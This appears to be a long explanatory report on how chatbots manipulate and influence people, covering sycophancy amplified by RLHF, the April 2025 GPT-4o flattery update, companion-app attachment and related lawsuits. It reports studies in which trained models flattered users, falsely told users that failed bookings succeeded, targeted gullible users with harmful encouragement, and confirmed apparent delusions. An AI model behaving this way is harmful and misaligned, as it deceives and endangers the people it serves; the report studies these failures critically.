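The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that a chatbot with a hidden goal can steer people towards a product or bad advice without most of them noticing, and that the company instructing it needs no expertise in psychology. That is worrying for anyone who shops or asks for advice through a chatbot, even if the chatbot persuades people mostly through ordinary selective argument.

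Average results may also hide stronger effects on vulnerable people. For good ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects. Someone who is in debt or depressed may react much more strongly to guilt or false urgency than a healthy volunteer making imaginary purchases. In the purchase decisions, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts, which hints at such a difference, but the researchers tested many personal traits and one of them could easily have stood out by chance. Guilt may also work better on people who are attached to a chatbot, such as users of companion apps that send reproachful messages when they say goodbye.

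These studies did not test for "superhuman efficiency", because none of them included human manipulators. They compared chatbots with cards, a search engine or other chatbots. The experiments in which AI beat debaters and fundraisers did include skilled humans, but the AI had instructions to inform people, not to manipulate them. A fair test would have chatbots and experienced high-pressure salespeople sell the same product to the same customers.

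A chatbot could also be efficient because it reaches so many people, even if it isn't especially good at manipulation. In an invented example, a con artist writes to 20 people a day and deceives 10 percent of them, while a chatbot writes to 10,000 and deceives 1 percent. The con artist is ten times as likely to deceive each person, but he deceives two people a day while the chatbot deceives 100.

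## Flattery learned from users' approval

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told a chatbot to persuade or manipulate someone. But a chatbot can also learn a manipulative habit without being told to, because the second stage of its training favours replies that raters like. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree more often.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

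Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this process. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For each request, training looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

(average reward) − (1/β) × (distance from the original model)

The reward is the reward model's score. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it stops the chatbot from drifting too far from what it already does well. The number β sets how hard the training pushes, because a large β makes it cheap to move away from the original model. The solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

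new probability = (old probability) × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user writes that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon and asks how wide it is. The original model corrects her 80 percent of the time and accepts the claim 20 percent of the time. When raters compare the two answers, 60 percent prefer the agreeable one. If we set the correction's reward at 0, the usual formula for raters' choices gives the agreeable answer a reward of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With β = 1, the agreeable answer has a weight of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, against 0.8 for the correction, and its probability rises from 20 to 27 percent. With β = 5, it rises to 65 percent. With β = 10, it rises to 94 percent, so the trained chatbot would give the correction only 6 percent of the time, although 40 percent of raters preferred it.

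By the same arithmetic, training can also reduce flattery. If 60 percent of raters prefer the correction, training with β = 5 cuts the share of agreeable answers from 20 to 3 percent. Training also adds less flattery when the model is confident of its facts. If the model gave the agreeable answer only 1 percent of the time before training, the raters who like agreement would raise that to just 7 percent at β = 5.

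Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the team generated several replies to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions as the number of replies grew, and less common on the others. The reward models therefore score corrections higher on most questions, but training a chatbot with them would make it more likely to agree with the user's mistake on a substantial minority.

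Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem grows when people rate answers to their own questions. Users who hold a misconception will mark down an answer that corrects it, whereas an outside rater may not share the misconception. They have not tested this, but it is a reason to worry about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies, which give companies free ratings from users.

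The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring the agreeable answer back to 20 percent. This is difficult to apply because software has to recognise when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the mistake. A chatbot trained on this reward may learn forms of agreement that the software misses.

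### Simulated users and the gullible 2 percent

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) was an early demonstration of how extreme this behavior could become. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some users confided in the chatbot as they would in a therapist and wanted encouragement to take drugs or become violent. Others asked it to book a flight, but its booking tool always failed.

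At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It learned to make these false claims because users who couldn't see that the bookings had failed rewarded them.

The best-known result comes from a version in which only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible advice. The formula above explains why this can happen. Training adjusts the probabilities for each conversation separately, so the highest total reward comes from treating the two kinds of user differently whenever the text reveals which kind is typing. The hint didn't have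 to mention gullibility for this to happen.

Safeguards only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more, but the booking assistant then switched from lying to talking people out of their trips. Standard sycophancy tests showed no change in the model that targeted 2 percent of users, because they measure average behaviour.

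However, the study used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues decided what those users would reward. They admit that one of their setups, in which users enjoy a harmful act and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The study shows what a chatbot can learn from training on approval if such users exist and the company trusts their ratings.

Later work with a commercial reward model gave a milder result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a user invites a bad reply, for instance by asking the chatbot to confirm a dubious belief or to decide what is right. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the best using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed how common bad replies were. That is far from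 the runaway behaviour in the simulations, although a company would want its reward model to make such replies less common.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI had meanwhile discovered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

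By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked good separately. They included fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

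An invented example shows how a small change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering one 1.0 higher. If clicks count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 higher overall. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 higher, and training then enlarges that lead.

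OpenAI's automatic tests missed the change because none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also missed it, because it measured whether people liked the answers. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with personality or honesty block a launch even when user trials look good, and to try some models on volunteers before releasing them.

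This account comes from OpenAI, the company at fault, which called it an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed. Still, OpenAI had little reason to blame its own use of customer feedback if that feedback was harmless. The episode is also relevant to whether the machine or the company is to blame. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked for a flattering model, which supports Harari's point that companies set a goal without choosing the means. But OpenAI was in control, since it removed the worst behaviour within days of deciding to. Restoring an older model is easier than training sycophancy out of one, though, and milder sycophancy remained common throughout the industry.

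### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In one case, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins, according to The Decoder.

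The 49 percent figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view. But the first version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, from October 2025, gave the gap as 47 percent and presented each model's result as a difference from a human rate of 39 percent. If that gap is in percentage points, the models sided with the user about 86 percent of the time (39 + 47), rather than 57 percent (39 × 1.47).

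However, these rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly did not endorse what the user had done. The typical model gave such a reply to only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, and the models often neither praised nor criticised. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold when they also count implicit endorsement.

On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, again leaving aside replies that took no clear position. People on Reddit are judging strangers and have no friendship to protect, so a user's friends might well have been more forgiving. The danger is that people who ask a chatbot for an outside opinion get a response closer to the support of a loyal friend.

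All of these models predate October 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that sycophancy had declined from one generation of models to the next but had not disappeared, though it gave no figures. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when someone described the idea for a paper on sycophancy to Gemini 3 Pro, it replied that this was a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". This is only weak evidence that newer models still flatter users, because it is a single reply and the topic may deserve the praise.

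### Quarrels and convictions

Cheng and colleagues then examined what flattery does to people who ask for advice. In the first version of the paper, 804 people imagined a conflict in which, by general agreement, they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. Another 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot either to endorse users about as often as commercial models do or to avoid endorsing them.

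After the imaginary conflicts, people who had read the flattering reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the conversations about real quarrels, the effects were smaller, about 1 point and half a point respectively. The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and concludes that even a single interaction has such effects.

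The smaller figures are the better guide to real life, because those participants knew the other person and remembered the quarrel. But the researchers asked people what they were willing to do and did not check whether anyone apologised. They also compared two chatbots with each other, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable chatbot persuading people to make peace. Some participants may also have been right to hold their ground, since the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and the chatbot was given only one side.

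One likely explanation is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person, and how things might look to that person, less often than the other chatbot did. Yet participants rated its answers about 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would be training it to say less about the other person.

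In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. When they could choose, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, and they considered it unbiased but thought the challenging chatbot was highly biased.

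Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, but the one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly through information. It also makes the problem harder to fix, because a company could remove every compliment and still leave its users more convinced of what they already believed.

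In most of the persuasion experiments, a chatbot pushed many people towards the same view. A flattering chatbot instead pushes each person further in the direction they already lean. A survey that tracked only average opinion could miss this effect, because opponents could move apart while the average stayed the same.

### A week of real conversations

In the same study that tested Anthropic's reward model, Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Claude's consumer website, for what they call disempowerment potential. This is the potential for a conversation to give users false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or the user handed over many personal decisions.

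| Risk in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over personal decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. At Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

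Chatbots most often distorted people's beliefs by validating what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. In most cases the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it in the next message. Users also asked "am I wrong?" about quarrels, and the chatbot judged people it had never heard from, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Anthropic argues that users are not passive victims, because they ask Claude to judge for them and it does. That is true, but a company that knows people will ask for verdicts still decides how its chatbot answers them.

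These figures measure risk, and there is less evidence of actual harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, appeared in 0.018 percent. Real harm could be more common, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice led to harm, such as the end of a relationship.

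It could also be less common, because the classifier makes mistakes. Its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but there are only four levels, so rating a "moderate" case "severe" counts as agreement. Wrongly flagging just one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the rate for severe distortion of beliefs. The analysis also covers only Anthropic's chatbot, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time.

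The study also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of regretting something they had done, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it. A company could not learn from these users' ratings that its chatbot had misled them.

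In the same sample, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have behaved worse, users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, or people with ordinary complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the models improved.

### Delusions and long conversations

The most alarming claim about flattery is that it can make people delusional, meaning that they firmly hold false beliefs despite clear evidence against them. Sharma and colleagues cite work by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and others that links long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. Their own analysis contains groups of conversations that seem to resemble these cases. In some, Claude told users 30 to 50 times or more that ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, proved that someone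 was following them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god.

These conversations show that a chatbot sometimes reinforces what looks like a delusion, but they don't show how often chatbot users become delusional. The figure of 1 in 1,300 counts conversations, not people, and includes cases in which the chatbot made something up. Nobody examined the users, so some may have been writing fiction or testing the chatbot. A clinician who writes a case report has examined the patient, but the report can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

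Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Then more than 160,000 of those users would fall ill within a year, and many would have been talking to ChatGPT at the time. The illness may also lead people to the chatbot. Someone who is sleeping badly, has fallen out with friends and suspects a plot has good reason to talk to a chatbot, which is available all night and doesn't argue.

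There is also a plausible case for causation. United Nations University describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can fall into "delusional spiraling" with a sycophantic chatbot. For example, suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he has found a secret pattern in share prices. He believes that the chatbot agrees with 90 percent of true ideas and 30 percent of false ones, so he should triple the odds that he is right each time it agrees. His confidence rises to 75 percent after three rounds of agreement and 96 percent after five. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement isn't evidence for his idea. He reasoned correctly from a mistaken view of the chatbot. The calculation shows that a person can become confident in an unfounded belief without being mentally ill. It doesn't show that this happens often, and most people have friends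 or financial losses to correct them.

It is also unclear who is at risk. Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of false beliefs and lost judgement rose with signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or isolation. This correlation doesn't show whether these users had been ill before. Cheng and colleagues suggest that anyone can be susceptible to flattery, because personality and attitudes to AI barely changed their results. But their participants discussed minor quarrels, and becoming too sure of oneself after an argument is very different from losing touch with reality.

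To settle the question, researchers would have to assess the mental health of a large number of people, follow them over time, and compare new cases of psychosis between heavy chatbot users and the rest. Even then, the heavy users might differ in other ways.

A chatbot could also harm someone whose illness it didn't cause. In the conversations about persecution, Claude rarely or inconsistently questioned the story or suggested seeing a professional. If someone in the early stages of psychosis hears dozens of times that the plot is real, he may put off treatment or confront the people he suspects. Researchers could study that harm more easily. For example, they could randomly give some users a version that questions such claims earlier, then compare how many users in each group later describe seeing a doctor or confronting someone.

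## Emotional attachment to chatbots

Flattery gives people a reason to come back to a chatbot, and Harari expects some of them to grow attached to it. His argument also depends on people letting a chatbot they are attached to change their opinions. Researchers have learned a good deal about the attachment but have hardly tested whether it gives chatbots this influence.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas of Harvard Business School lists four signs by which psychologists recognise attachment. People try to stay close to someone, turn to them for comfort, feel secure enough in the relationship to try new things elsewhere, and suffer when it ends. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions (chatbots designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant) show all four, although he considers the evidence for the sense of security tentative. Users don't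 have to believe that the chatbot is a person to become attached. Television viewers have long felt close to presenters who don't know they exist, which researchers call a parasocial relationship, and chatbots make such a relationship easier because they reply.

### How a bond could form

Suppose a man who has moved to a new city tells a chatbot that his colleagues ignore him at lunch. He would be embarrassed to tell a friend, but he assumes software won't think less of him. The chatbot replies sympathetically and asks which colleague he likes best. The next evening it asks how lunch went. He feels it knows him, so he tells it about his divorce. Psychologists call this pattern social penetration, in which two people grow closer by telling each other more and more personal things.

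Developers can strengthen each step. The chatbot's sympathy comes partly from training on users' ratings. A developer can also have the chatbot ask follow-up questions or share invented confidences, which invite the user to confide in return. To give the chatbot a memory, software stores earlier conversations and adds some of that text to what the model reads before each reply. A phone app makes the chatbot available even when friends are asleep. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty, a tactic tested in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

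De Freitas thinks this combination is unusually powerful. A dog is always there but can't discuss a divorce, and a friend who can may be busy or side with the other spouse. In a survey he cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below all their human relationships. The apps' design may explain the difference, but people who want a close relationship with a chatbot are also more likely to choose Replika.

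Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, proposed that users first see a chatbot as something that can think and act, then feel a parasocial bond with it, then engage and disclose more, and finally become attached. They tested this sequence by surveying 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. The survey measured each step in several ways, which gave 840 possible chains from the first step to the last. Every chain was statistically significant except those that included the tone of what users disclosed. When the team swapped the two middle steps, about half of the chains were no longer significant.

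This support is weaker than it sounds because the survey measured every step at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who loves a chatbot will probably give high ratings on every question, which would make nearly every chain look significant. When Hwang and colleagues considered the measures together, three stood out consistently: the chatbot's apparent ability to think and act, the feeling of friendship, and how actively people engaged with it. Disclosure did not, so a bond may depend less on telling secrets than the theory assumes.

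The team then had 110 of these users talk once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was told to listen and respond and could draw on earlier conversations. At first, participants rated it much like their own companions, apparently out of habit. In the second week, its ratings fell further below their companions' on 16 of 22 measures, but the gap then began to narrow. By the fourth week, attachment ratings for the two no longer differed clearly, although participants still felt their relationship with the new chatbot was less intense and expected to miss it less.

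Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop within a few conversations, even with a generic chatbot. But only 84 people finished the study, and those who dropped out tended to be less engaged, which alone would raise the later ratings. All the participants already had an AI companion, so the study provides little evidence about how someone who has never wanted one would react.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

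Experiments that assign people to different chatbots avoid some of these problems. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial of 981 adults, whom they asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal subjects, impersonal subjects or a free choice of subject, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

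In the first version of the paper, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. A later revision reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

In both versions, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. News reports often presented this correlation as evidence that chatbots caused these effects, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned how much time people spent with it. Loneliness may instead lead people to use a chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for someone who became lonely after a breakup in the second week and then spent evenings with ChatGPT.

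The absence of effects is also uncertain, because with about 327 people in each voice or text condition, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. De Freitas also points out that the trial had no group without a chatbot. It could therefore compare voice with text, but couldn't show whether using ChatGPT for a month was better or worse than not using it.

### Turning friendliness up and down

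In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly changed how friendly a chatbot was. They applied a technique called steering to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Most of the team worked at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

While a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a direction in those numbers, v, that separates friendly, relationship-seeking replies from cold and formal ones. They then changed the numbers during each conversation:

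new numbers = old numbers + λ × v

At λ = 0 the model is unchanged. At λ = 1 it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows interest in the user. At λ = −1 it avoids these behaviors. Users cannot easily override this setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they can with a written instruction.

The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study also varied the subject of conversation, which was either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates. Some versions of the model could remember earlier conversations. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

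| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Willingness to share personal information | 2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |

This is good evidence that a company can increase attachment by changing how its chatbot talks. However, the comparison is with deliberately cold chatbots, so users' dislike of those may explain part of each difference. Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower when the model was even friendlier. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023.

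People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month. Much of that increase came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to that loss.

At the end, participants could take a little extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study of people who had talked with it only once, which implies a rate of about 28 percent in that group. Politeness alone wouldn't explain why goodbyes were more common after a month. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

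About 23 percent of participants liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder when conversations ended, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call signs of dependency. There was one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the relationship-seeking chatbot was used for emotional conversations. The researchers identified these cases from trends in participants' ratings, not from a diagnosed disorder.

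Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no effect on most of the other outcomes. Even without memory, the friendly versions seemed 13 points more personalised. The man in the example might have felt known because the chatbot sounded interested, whether or not it remembered his lunch.

### Does a chatbot relieve loneliness?

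The evidence of benefit is strongest for the hour or so after a conversation. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, loneliness fell after each conversation, but the reductions did not build up. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that their friendly versions lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month.

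There is less evidence of lasting benefits. After four weeks, people who used the friendly and cold versions did equally well on measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and any difference in loneliness and social connection was probably less than 0.1 standard deviations. In another trial, which De Freitas summarises, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, but with about 90 people in each, the trial would probably have detected only a fairly large effect.

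In a trial at several colleges with a more favourable result, students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who got nothing. But people often report improvement when they receive any help they hope will work, and the trial can't rule this out because it had no group that received a different kind of help. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage, but many lonely people could arrange a brief meeting too.

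The most striking benefit claimed for Replika is that it has prevented suicides. In a survey of 1,006 student users, 30 wrote without being asked that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may well be right, but the survey can't show what would have happened without the app, and it would have missed anyone who died because the app made things worse.

Evidence of harm is subject to the same objections. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots about their use and their loneliness, but a survey at one moment can't separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people turned to it. The randomised evidence of harm is slight. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent the month on emotional conversations scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who discussed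 policy, a difference that would move an average person from the 50th to about the 48th percentile. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, and the policy group was better off than them, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit rather than damage.

All of these are averages over volunteers who were mostly well, so they could hide benefits to some people and harm to others.

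### How common companionship is

Before the trial, 33 percent of the British participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight percent did so every week and 4 percent every day. Most of this use was of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and very little was of companionship apps. The sample matched the census on basic characteristics, but people who sign up to talk with an AI for a month may be keener on it than most people.

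*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 4 percent of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12 percent used them for emotional support or advice. The much-quoted figure that 72 percent of American teenagers have used an AI companion comes from a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, and it includes anyone who has tried one once. In that survey, 13 percent used one daily and 12 percent used one for emotional or mental health support.

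Using a chatbot for comfort is much more common than depending on it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million users a week, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and on software that looks for rare cases, so it could be far off in either direction.

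Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of emotional overreliance in conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for research. They defined overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's independence. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate it, such as having trouble leaving the conversation or letting the chatbot make important decisions. After removing role-play, they found at least one of these behaviours in 63 percent of 114 conversations. They found visible signs of harm, such as damage to the user's wellbeing or relationships, in 12 conversations (10.5 percent).

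The 63 percent figure makes the problem sound more pervasive than it is. Only about one user message in ten contained such a behaviour. If these messages were scattered at random, a conversation with ten user messages would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. Nguyen and colleagues stress that a single sign means little and that overreliance did not necessarily lead to harm. They were more concerned about combinations of signs, such as when someone already distressed came to doubt their own judgement and had nobody else to ask. The donors were also a selected group, and half of those whose records had usable dates had a history of only a few hours. The study therefore shows what overreliance can look like but is weak evidence of how common it is among long-term users.

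### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People may not notice how attached they are to a chatbot until they lose it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had toned down GPT-4o's flattery that spring. Many users protested the removal, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

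Users can object to a new version of a chatbot without being attached to the old one. Some complained about GPT-5 because it wrote differently or disrupted their work routines, as customers do when a company redesigns any popular program. De Freitas and colleagues therefore compared Reddit posts about the change with posts from 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play. Both changes caused anger and sadness, but the Replika posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more statements that the companion was gone. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

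People who post on Reddit after an unwelcome update are not typical users, and their posts don't show how long the distress lasted. In a survey, Replika users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their companion as at losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and a pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of the companion app Soulmate reported anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down.

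The GPT-4o episode also shows how much power the company has over such a relationship. OpenAI could end it with an update and restore it only for people who paid.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had become close to a chatbot. Their claims are allegations that courts have to test.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI character that he experienced as a romantic partner, and that he withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, without deciding whether her claims were true, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which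 Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California that month, four of them over suicides.

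The conversations in such cases can show what a chatbot wrote, and some of it may be indefensible whatever its effect. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused a death. A suicidal teenager may confide in a chatbot because he is already in danger, and the chatbot may then make the danger worse, do nothing, or delay him from telling another person. These cases also can't show how often any of this happens.

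### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

People often trust friends more than strangers, so they may well give more weight to an opinion from a chatbot they care about. But the experiments closest to testing this give mixed results, and none studied people who had grown attached to the chatbot persuading them.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm and whether it adapted its answers to the user's situation. The most persuasive of the four versions was neutral in tone and did not adapt its answers. However, the 407 participants had just met the assistant, and warmth may seem like salesmanship in a first conversation but not after a year.

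*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) found some support for the opposite view. Participants talked with one AI agent that tried to persuade them and another that played a fellow listener. Their attitudes changed most when an icebreaker session came first and the second agent then accepted the argument. But a few minutes of small talk is very different from emotional attachment, and the main effect came from seeing the other agent agree.

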